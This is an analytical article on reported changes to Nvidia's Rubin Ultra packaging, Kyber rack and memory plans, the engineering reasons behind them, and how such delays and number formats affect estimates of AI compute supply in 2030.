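The first report came about two weeks after GTC. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a claim in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that production plans were still based on two dies. In June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had canceled the four-die version because of "manufacturing execution concerns". According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, the replacement would have eight memory stacks instead of 16.

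On July 5, SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber rack was more than 12 months late. Nvidia had planned a substitute, the NVL72x2, which bolted two current racks back to back. It dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to what SemiAnalysis called the "odd design and heavy operational burden" (quoted in The Next Web, *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*).

Reports about memory followed within weeks. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 GB and 256 GB of memory, and some with HBM4 instead of the newer HBM4E. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is evaluating four kinds of memory stack and hasn't chosen one.

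Nvidia answered the Kyber report with one sentence, "Our roadmap is intact." It gave no details when Tom's Hardware followed up, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), so it may have meant either the original roadmap or one it had already revised. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, treats the reply as a denial. Tom's Hardware reports that Colette Kress said on November 17 that "our roadmap is on track". Nvidia did not give Rubin Ultra's die count, its memory capacity or a date for Kyber in either statement.

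The evidence is strongest for the change to two dies, which Commercial Times reported almost three months before SemiAnalysis. TrendForce and The Information both describe smaller memory configurations, but only as options. The Kyber delay is less certain because the press coverage is based on a single SemiAnalysis post.

### Why a four-die package warps

Commercial Times puts the four-die package at 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, about twice the size of Rubin's. Packages this large tend to warp because silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius, while the organic board beneath it expands by roughly 15.

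The manufacturer solders the two together at around 250°C. As they cool, the board shrinks more than the silicon. Across a square package of eight reticles, about 83 mm wide, the difference comes to about 0.2 mm. The solder prevents the layers from sliding past each other, so the package bends, like the two-metal strip in an old thermostat. The height of the bend is:

height ≈ width² ÷ (8 × radius of curvature)

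Doubling a package's area doubles the height of the bend if the curvature stays the same. With a radius of curvature of 10 meters, chosen only for illustration, a four-reticle package bends by 43 micrometers and an eight-reticle package by 86. Hardwareluxx (2026) explains that micrometer-scale deformations can keep a chip from touching all its contacts. It also notes that warping is the presumed reason for the cancellation, since SemiAnalysis didn't name a specific fault.

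### Two small packages instead of one large one

A two-die Rubin Ultra would have about half the compute of the four-die version, but compute per wafer would stay the same because the roughly 60 dies on a logic wafer would fill 30 two-die packages instead of 15 four-die packages.

Smaller packages may even use packaging capacity better. A CoWoS wafer has room for 12 interposers of Rubin's size, which together carry 24 compute dies. By the same method of counting, it has room for six square 7.5-reticle interposers, which also carry 24 dies in total, but only five eight-reticle interposers, which carry 20. Assembly losses also matter. In a hypothetical case where 90 percent of small packages and 60 percent of large ones survived assembly, the same number of dies would give 1.5 times as much working compute in small packages.

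Commercial Times reports that Nvidia's total wafer orders at TSMC haven't changed, which supports this argument, and that Nvidia has moved more of its allocation to Blackwell. This shift could matter more than the redesign, because a Blackwell wafer provides less than a third as much FP8 compute as a Rubin wafer. But the two chips come from different production lines, and the newspaper expects demand for 3 nm wafers to stay high.

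Sources disagree somewhat about performance. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* and Wccftech report that Nvidia will make up the lost performance by mounting two-die packages together on a board. Two packages would match the original chip's peak, but a rack would then need 288 packages instead of 144 to reach its announced speed. Multiplying the old speed per package by the new number of packages would count the compute twice.

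Nvidia may still be pursuing a four-die design. On November 16, it announced Rubin HPC, a scientific computing chip planned for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) reports that the chip will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the small units that do general arithmetic. Rubin has 28,672 on two dies, so four such dies would have 57,344, and Nvidia could disable some of those cores to improve yield. Nvidia hasn't disclosed the layout, but a four-die design would suggest that it thinks the packaging problem can be solved by 2028.

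### Why Kyber's circuit board is hard to make

Kyber replaces the copper cables of today's NVL72 racks with a rigid circuit board called a midplane. The compute trays plug into one side and the switch trays into the other, at right angles to the compute trays.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe a Kyber rack with 36 compute trays, each holding four Rubin Ultras, and 72 switch chips. Every accelerator needs 72 pairs of wires to reach the switches, so the rack needs 10,368 pairs, or 20,736 wires. This is probably the basis for SemiAnalysis' estimate that a version with cables would need more than 20,000 of them. According to the Miami Herald's *Nvidia's reported AI delay gives rivals an opening*, SemiAnalysis also expected the cables to add over 30 percent to the rack's weight and to degrade the signals.

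Tom's Hardware cites trade analyses that describe the midplane as a 78-layer board of almost a square meter, pressed together from three 26-layer sections. The gaps between its copper traces are 25 micrometers or less. The layers have to line up even though heat and pressure stretch them slightly during manufacture. A stretch of 0.01 percent moves a point by 100 micrometers over one meter, at least four times the gap between traces, so a drilled hole can miss its target.

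The traces also have to keep their electrical impedance within 5 percent of the intended value. Impedance depends on a trace's width and on the thickness of the insulation around it. Wherever it changes, part of the signal bounces back:

reflected share = (new impedance − old impedance) ÷ (new impedance + old impedance)

A 5 percent step in impedance reflects about 2.4 percent of the signal's voltage. One such echo does little harm, but each signal passes through several connectors and drilled holes, and each adds its own echo. At this speed, successive symbols on the wire are less than 2 mm apart, so the echoes of one symbol interfere with the symbols that follow.

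One bad connection can also ruin a very expensive midplane. Patel and colleagues expect each rack to have two midplanes, each carrying half of the 10,368 pairs. If each pair had a 99.99 percent chance of working, only about 60 percent of the midplanes would have no faulty pairs.

Power equipment may be contributing to the delay, along with the midplane. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to Coinlive, that large-scale shipments of 800-volt power equipment will also slip to 2028. Kyber's planned 600 kW is hard to deliver at low voltage because it would take 12,000 amps at the 50 volts Nvidia uses on Rubin boards, compared with 750 amps at 800 volts.

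### What a late rack costs

A delay to Kyber doesn't have to delay Rubin Ultra. In March, Patel and colleagues already listed a version of Rubin Ultra for Oberon, the existing 72-accelerator rack. In Oberon racks, the chips would still add their full peak speed to the supply in 2027, but in smaller scale-up domains. The table assumes that each Rubin Ultra die is as fast as a Rubin die.

| One scale-up domain | Rubin | Rubin Ultra as announced | Rubin Ultra as reported for 2027 |
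|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 72 | 144 | 72 |
| Compute dies | 144 | 576 | 144 |
| FP8, dense (PFLOP/s) | 1,260 | About 5,000 | About 1,260 |
| Memory (TB) | 21 | 144 | 14–28 |

The reported domain has a quarter of the announced compute and at most a fifth of the memory. Training a 10-trillion-parameter model needs 180 TB of memory, which would fit in two Kyber racks as announced but would take 7 to 14 of the reported racks. More of the traffic would then have to use the slower network between racks.

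The loss of utilization is probably modest. The move from domains of eight accelerators to 72 came with only a 1.13-fold gain in utilization on DeepSeek-V3. If Kyber had brought the same gain, Rubin Ultras would do about 12 percent less training without it. Reinforcement learning could lose more, because large domains help most when a model is generating text.

Nvidia also planned a larger system called NVL576, which joins eight Oberon racks with optical links. SemiAnalysis expects it to be late or to ship in very small numbers, but this would reduce the supply of compute only slightly. In March, Patel and colleagues had expected only test volumes, partly because an earlier design had shown how much optical links add to the price.

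SemiAnalysis thinks AMD's MI500 series and Google's TPUs could win orders from Nvidia while Nvidia has no larger domain to offer. That would mainly change which companies get the wafers and memory.

### How much memory Rubin Ultra might lose

Much of the reported cut of about 80 percent in Rubin Ultra's memory, from 1 TB to 192 GB, comes from the smaller package. Nvidia announced about 250 GB per compute die for Rubin Ultra, and the smallest reported version has 96 GB per die. That is a third less than Rubin, which Nvidia sells with 144 GB per die.

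TrendForce's options differ in memory type and in the number of chips, or layers, per stack. The capacities below assume eight stacks per package, with 3 GB per layer for HBM4 (as in Rubin) and 4 GB per layer for HBM4E.

| Stack | Capacity per stack | Capacity per package | Packages from the same number of memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4E, 12 layers | 48 GB | 384 GB | 1× |
| HBM4, 12 layers | 36 GB | 288 GB | 1× |
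| HBM4E, 8 layers | 32 GB | 256 GB | 1.5× |
| HBM4, 8 layers | 24 GB | 192 GB | 1.5× |

The two eight-layer options give capacities of 256 and 192 GB, the same as The Information reported, which suggests that both reports describe the same tests.

Nvidia has two reasons to consider these changes. TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, and it isn't clear when suppliers' HBM4E will pass customers' required tests. Circuits Assembly says the yield of 12-layer HBM4E is also uncertain. A taller stack has more joints that can fail. TrendForce expected the test results in the second half of 2026 to determine Nvidia's choice.

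Tom's Hardware cites a report that all three HBM makers have sold their output through 2027, and quotes SK Hynix's chief executive as expecting supply to remain limited through 2030. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Those contracts may let Nvidia keep a larger memory configuration, leaving less memory for other chip designers. TrendForce reports that several cloud companies are considering smaller memory configurations for their own chips too.

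### Whether more chips make up for less memory

If memory supply limits accelerator production, eight-layer stacks raise both the number of accelerators and their total peak compute 1.5-fold. The gain per memory wafer may be smaller with HBM4E if its higher-capacity chips are also larger. The extra accelerators also need logic dies and packaging, so the gain could be well below 1.5-fold if 3 nm wafers are still scarce.

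A stack's bandwidth depends on the number of connections and the speed of each one, so using fewer layers doesn't make it slower. TrendForce's *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026) describes Nvidia as prioritizing connection speed over capacity, which would favor eight layers of HBM4E. Going back to HBM4 would probably provide less bandwidth than Nvidia had planned, which would slow memory-bound steps.

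Lower memory capacity also reduces utilization, because developers have to divide a model among more accelerators or recalculate intermediate results that no longer fit. With 1.5 times as many chips, total training compute would fall only if utilization dropped by more than a third. Even recalculating the whole forward pass would reduce useful work per chip by only a quarter, since it raises the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight. The larger number of chips would still do about 1.1 times as much training.

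Having 1.5 times as many accelerators, each with a third less memory, might not help reinforcement learning on long tasks. Caches for texts in progress may take up most of the memory during this training, so each accelerator could work on about a third fewer texts at once, and the total across all accelerators would stay about the same. One Nvidia customer told The Information that memory per GPU wasn't a top concern, but others may have different needs.

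### What could delay Feynman

Feynman, the architecture Nvidia plans for 2028, matters more to total supply because it should use new transistors. Patel and colleagues expect it to combine stacked dies, custom HBM, optical links and TSMC's A16 process, the successor to its 2 nm generation. Nvidia would have to make several difficult technologies work in one product.

Stacking a second die on top of the first is one way to avoid the warping problem, because it adds silicon without widening the package. Patel and colleagues expect hybrid bonding, which presses the copper pads of the two dies directly together without solder, so the connections can be spaced much more closely. But a speck of dust can hold the surfaces apart, and heat from one die has to pass through the other. Stacking uses as much silicon as placing the dies side by side, so it raises compute per CoWoS wafer but not, by itself,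 compute per logic wafer.

Packaging on rectangular panels would waste less area than packaging on round wafers. Five square interposers of eight reticles each cover less than half of a 300 mm wafer. A square panel 300 mm wide has only 27 percent more area but room for nine. Panels don't prevent warping, and a large panel can also bend during processing. Hardwareluxx reports that the industry is working on glass substrates to reduce warping. Glass is stiffer than the usual organic material, and manufacturers can match its thermal expansion more closely to silicon's. Nvidia's announced plans for Feynman include stacked dies but not panels.

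A delay to optical links would reduce supply the least. According to Coinlive, SemiAnalysis thinks mass production of switches with built-in optics could slip to 2028 or 2029 because of low yields, high costs and difficulty combining the optics with the chips. That could delay the NVL1152, which joins eight Kyber racks. But Patel and colleagues also expect Feynman racks with 72 and 144 packages connected by copper, so Nvidia could sell the chips without the optics.

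### When a delay reduces total compute

A late Feynman would reduce total compute if Nvidia had to fill its orders with less efficient chips. If Nvidia can replace every planned Feynman wafer with a Rubin Ultra wafer, the loss in that year's output is:

loss = s × (g − 1) ÷ (1 + s × (g − 1))

The compute lost if Feynman is delayed would depend on its planned share of wafers and on how much more compute it provides per wafer than Rubin Ultra. Nvidia hasn't published any performance figures for Feynman, so the second number is unknown. If Feynman were planned for half the wafers and provided twice as much compute per wafer, using Rubin Ultra in its place for a full year would cut that year's output by a third. If Feynman provided 1.3 times as much, the cut would be 13 percent.

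The loss is larger if Nvidia can't get replacement wafers. Rubin Ultra uses 3 nm production lines, which may already be full, while Feynman would use A16. If only Nvidia's design is late, TSMC can sell the A16 wafers to other customers, including other designers of AI chips. If the A16 process is late, every customer loses those wafers, and customers who can switch to another process have to use less dense transistors.

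Nvidia could start shipping a new chip on schedule and still produce fewer than planned. When Blackwell had problems in 2024, Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) expected them to reduce volumes more than they delayed the first shipments, with extra Hopper chips making up part of the difference. Nvidia could likewise ship its first Feynmans in 2028 and still make most of that year's accelerators with Rubin-generation dies.

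## From roadmaps to the compute supply of 2030

In 2024, shortly before Nvidia shipped its first Blackwells, Epoch AI estimated that chip makers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run in 2030. That would allow a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 24,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI's overall estimate of the largest feasible run was lower, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, mainly because of limits on electricity.

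### How Epoch AI reached 100 million

Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew each input from a range. A simpler calculation with one middle value per input gives almost the same answer.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting output | 2 million H100s in 2024 | |
| More chips | 30 to 100 percent a year, middle value 61 percent | |
| Faster chips | 44 percent a year | New compute grows 2.3-fold a year |
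| World total in mid-2030 | Everything made since the start of 2024 | 390 million H100-equivalents |
| Available to one run | The largest laboratory holds 33 percent and trains with 80 percent of that | 100 million H100-equivalents |
| Speed in use | 40 percent of the H100's FP8 peak | 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Running time | 2 to 9 months, middle value 4.2 months | 9 × 10^29 FLOP |

The 100 million is therefore one laboratory's share, and the implied world total is nearly four times as large. Separately, the study also gives 100 million H100-equivalents as the world output needed for training runs to keep growing fourfold a year, although a run on that trend would need only about 20 million of them.

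The 80 percent share for training comes from a rule of thumb that serving a model takes about as much compute as training it. If training compute quadruples every year, a laboratory in 2030 uses four units of compute to train new models for every unit it uses to serve the previous year's. If training compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the share falls to 58 percent.

Epoch AI assumes that chip speed grows 44 percent a year, which would make a new chip in 2030 about nine times as fast as one from 2024. But it projects the number of dies, so the speed should also be measured per die. Epoch AI notes that the number of chips may grow more slowly than the number of dies if several dies share a package. Multiplying the growth in dies by the growth in speed per package would therefore count the extra dies in each package twice.

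| Growth in speed a year, H100 to Rubin | Per package | Per die |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 42% | 19% |
| FP8 | 72% | 45% |

Nvidia has delivered almost exactly the growth per die that Epoch AI assumed in FP8, the format it expected developers to train in by 2030. Growth in BF16 has been less than half of what Epoch AI assumed. At 19 percent a year, a die would become only 2.8 times as fast in six years. Epoch AI left out 4-bit training because it wasn't clear that the method would work in practice.

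### The estimate in Rubins

One hundred million H100-equivalents is about 11 million Rubin packages in FP8, or about 25 million in BF16. At 36 good dies per wafer, and before packaging losses, making them would take about 630,000 wafers for the FP8 figure or 1.4 million for the BF16 figure.

At 2.5 kW each, the 11 million Rubins needed for training in FP8 would draw 28 GW, and the 25 million needed for BF16 would draw 62 GW. Epoch AI estimated that one developer could obtain between 2 and 45 GW for a training run spread over several American data centers. Only the FP8 run would fit within that range, and the BF16 run would require later, more efficient chips.

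### Growth since 2024

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI in October 2026. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when H100 production took off. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, which wasn't yet in the sales figures.

This is slightly faster than the 2.3-fold growth in the simplified calculation, and the starting level was also higher. The calculation gives 8 to 10 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including chips made before 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the actual amount sold by then at about 20 million. Part of the difference is that Nvidia shipped about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales data, while the 2024 study expected at most 2 million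 H100s. The calculation also leaves out other companies' output from 2024 onward.

If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have 390 million H100-equivalents in early 2029 rather than in mid-2030, as Epoch AI's study implied. The largest single training run still may not be larger than the study expected, because compute is less concentrated than it assumed. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that. If the largest laboratory has 15 percent of the world's compute instead of the 33 percent the study assumed, it would have slightly less compute than the study implied even if the world total were twice as large.

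*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, separates the growth due to faster chips from the growth due to additional chips, which none of these totals does. In its dataset of more than 500 systems, the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. By its count, the two factors contributed equally, with speed per chip and the number of chips each growing 1.6-fold a year.

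Counting dies instead of packages gives a very different split. New compute that grows 2.5-fold a year grows 6.25-fold in two years. If the whole industry moved from the H100 to Blackwell in that time, speed per package and the number of packages each rose 2.5-fold. But each Blackwell package has two dies, so the number of dies rose fivefold and the speed of each die only 1.26-fold. This split is rough because other designers' chips changed in different ways, but most of the recent growth probably came from producing more silicon rather than from the design improvements on roadmaps.

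### What a million dies can do

Rubin changes this balance for developers who train in short number formats. Suppose TSMC delivers one million good Rubin dies, enough for 500,000 packages. In 100 days at 40 percent utilization, they would provide:

training compute = 500,000 × peak FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds

| 500,000 Rubins for 100 days | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak per package (PFLOP/s) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
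| Training compute at 40% utilization (FLOP) | 7 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^28 |
| Utilization measured on Blackwell | 36% | 21% | 18% |
| Training compute at measured utilization (FLOP) | 6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^28 |

At the same 40 percent utilization, a million H100 dies would provide half as much compute in BF16 (3.4 × 10^27 FLOP) and less than a quarter as much in FP8 (6.8 × 10^27 FLOP).

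Assuming the same utilization for all three formats overstates the throughput of the shorter ones. The measured utilization comes from Hu's 8-billion-parameter model for BF16 and NVFP4, and from Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 training for FP8. With these values, NVFP4 provides 4.4 times as many operations as BF16, instead of almost nine times as many with equal utilization, and each NVFP4 operation may be worth slightly less than a BF16 one.

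### Three cases for 2030

Extending the example to 2030 requires assumptions about chips that Nvidia hasn't described in detail:

- TSMC delivers one million good dies a year from 2024 to 2030. The last row of the table below instead lets output grow 1.6-fold a year, with one million dies in 2026.
- All the dies have the speed of Nvidia's.
- A new generation takes over all production in the year after its launch, as Blackwell roughly did in 2025. Production consists of H100s in 2024, Blackwells in 2025 and 2026, Rubins and Rubin Ultras in 2027 and 2028, and Feynmans in 2029 and 2030.
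- A Rubin Ultra die is as fast as a Rubin die.
- A Feynman die is 1.6 times as fast as a Rubin die in every format, a guess that matches Rubin's BF16 gain over Blackwell.
- Chips made in 2030 run for a quarter of that year on average, because of the time needed for production, shipping and installation. Older chips run all year, and nobody retires any.
- Packaging, memory and electricity are sufficient for every die.

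In the late case, Feynman takes over production in 2030 instead of 2029, and Nvidia fills the gap with Rubin-generation dies. The third case keeps the original schedule but counts only the gains in BF16.

| Available during 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | On schedule, FP8 | One year late, FP8 | On schedule, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and Blackwell | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rubin and Rubin Ultra | 8.8 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
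| Feynman | 8.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Total, constant output | 21 | 19 | 12 |
| Total, output growing 1.6-fold a year | 61 | 51 | 29 |

With constant output and 40 percent utilization, these chips could do 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days in the first case, 1.3 × 10^29 in the second and 4 × 10^28 in the third. The BF16 figure is the lowest partly because the H100 does half as many operations per second in BF16 as in FP8.

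A year's delay lowers the estimated supply by about 12 percent if output is constant and 18 percent if it grows. Counting only BF16 gains lowers it by 45 and 52 percent, respectively. The number format therefore affects the estimate about three times as much as the delay, although delays get far more news coverage.

These are the losses if Nvidia can get replacement wafers for its older chips. If it instead lost all of its 2029 output, the supply would fall by a third in the constant-output case and by almost half in the growing-output case. A loss that large seems unlikely while TSMC still has its 3 nm lines.

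### The older chips that remain

In the example with constant output, H100s and Blackwells provide 17 percent of the FP8 supply and 30 percent of the BF16 supply. With growing output, they provide 4 and 8 percent.

The world's actual stock of chips is closer to the case with growing output. According to the sales data, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 account for only about 1.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore expects retired chips to have little effect on its totals, and doesn't subtract them. Installation delays matter more at present. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six.

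Developers also tend to stop using chips for frontier training before the chips wear out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. If that pattern holds, frontier training would end around 2026 on the H100, 2028 on Blackwell and 2030 on Rubin. Developers can still use older chips to serve models or run experiments, which frees newer ones for the largest training runs.

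### The largest uncertainties

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the FP8 case with growing output. The last column is the highest resulting supply of training compute divided by the lowest.

| Assumption | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in die output from 2027 | 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year | 3.1 |
| Utilization | 20% to 50% | 2.5 |
| Number format | BF16 or FP8 gains | 2.1 |
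| Share of compute used for training | 50% to 80% | 1.6 |
| Feynman's gain per die | 1.3-fold to 2-fold | 1.3 |
| Feynman's arrival in volume | On schedule or a year late | 1.2 |
| Blackwell's share of output in 2027 and 2028 | None or half | 1.1 |
| H100s and Blackwells still running in 2030 | None or all | 1.04 |

The range for die output is the one Epoch AI used in 2024, and it may be too low. If die output did increase fivefold in two years during the move to Blackwell, it grew about 2.2-fold a year. Sustaining that rate would be harder now that AI chips take most of TSMC's 3 nm wafers.

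Some of these uncertainties partly offset each other. Developers who switch from BF16 to FP8 gain peak speed but usually lose utilization, so multiplying the two ranges would exaggerate the total uncertainty. Even so, the growth of output and the way developers use the chips both matter more than Feynman's exact speed or launch date. A forecast of one laboratory's largest run also has to include its running time and its share of the world's chips, which together vary 18-fold and have a much larger effect than any assumption in the table.

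### Whether growth slows after 2028

The growing-output case assumes that customers can pay for more silicon every year. In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the internet forum LessWrong, argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that they probably won't be able to do so for much longer.

Nesov starts with the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells in 2026, with about 160 times the BF16 speed of the GPT-4 system, or growth of 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, since the cost of a leading system rises about 2.35-fold a year while compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold.

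At that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped growing after 2028, the compute in training systems would grow only as fast as compute per dollar, which improves 1.4-fold a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

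One reply to Nesov's article divides growth into physical factors instead. Speed per unit of chip area grows about 1.35-fold a year, total chip area 1.65-fold, and the share of chips used in the largest run 1.5-fold, which multiply to about 3.4-fold. The share can't grow forever, and the commenter expects the other two factors to slow to about 1.2 and 1.3, which would leave total growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years rather than 22.

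The same commenter suggests that chip designers' profit margins could fall when spending stops growing, so that the same money buys more compute. Nesov answers that these margins make up at most 60 percent of a system's cost, and that eliminating them would be a one-time gain worth less than three years of progress. Another reply points out that chip factories may run short of capacity around 2028, so more money might not buy proportionally more chips.

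Number formats also affect how much compute could grow after spending stops rising. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin costs 1.9 times as much per hour to own and run as a GB200. Per dollar, it therefore provides 1.8 times as much peak FP8 compute but about 18 percent less peak BF16 compute. At these costs, a developer with a fixed budget who stayed with BF16 would gain nothing from switching to Rubin, apart from any improvement in utilization.

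Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* makes the case for continued growth. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, slightly faster than Nesov assumed. Epoch AI writes that these trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Large sites take about two years to build, so some of the capacity for 2028 is already planned. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest known data center.

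The 2024 study also argued that much larger investments, in the trillions of dollars, could make economic sense if AI could replace even a modest fraction of human work, because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year.

But Epoch AI has also published arguments for a slowdown. It estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a new model and releasing it, because the laboratory needs new data centers, then power plants and eventually chip factories. Investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next step would have to wait longer each time. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI thinks the delay could be about half as long, and suggests that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from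 other work.

In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI added that the leading laboratories are still growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030.

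Nesov and Epoch AI therefore agree fairly closely about how fast chips improve. They differ on whether AI companies will earn enough, or convince investors that they soon will, for spending to keep growing at its recent pace after about 2028.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, much faster than Epoch AI thinks the company can sustain. But Epoch AI reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. They would then have to fund any further increase from savings, borrowing or new investors, unless their income grew just as fast.

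A slowdown that starts after 2028 would have only a limited effect on the supply in 2030. If new compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 1.2 billion H100-equivalents would be available during 2030, counted in 8-bit operations. If growth dropped to 1.4-fold after 2028, there would be about 740 million, or 38 percent less. Both figures are well above the 390 million implied by the 2024 estimate. But at Rubin's site power per H100-equivalent, even 740 million would draw about 210 GW, compared with tens of gigawatts for all AI data centers in late 2025. Unless later chips are much more efficient, limits on electricity could slow growth before limits on investment do.
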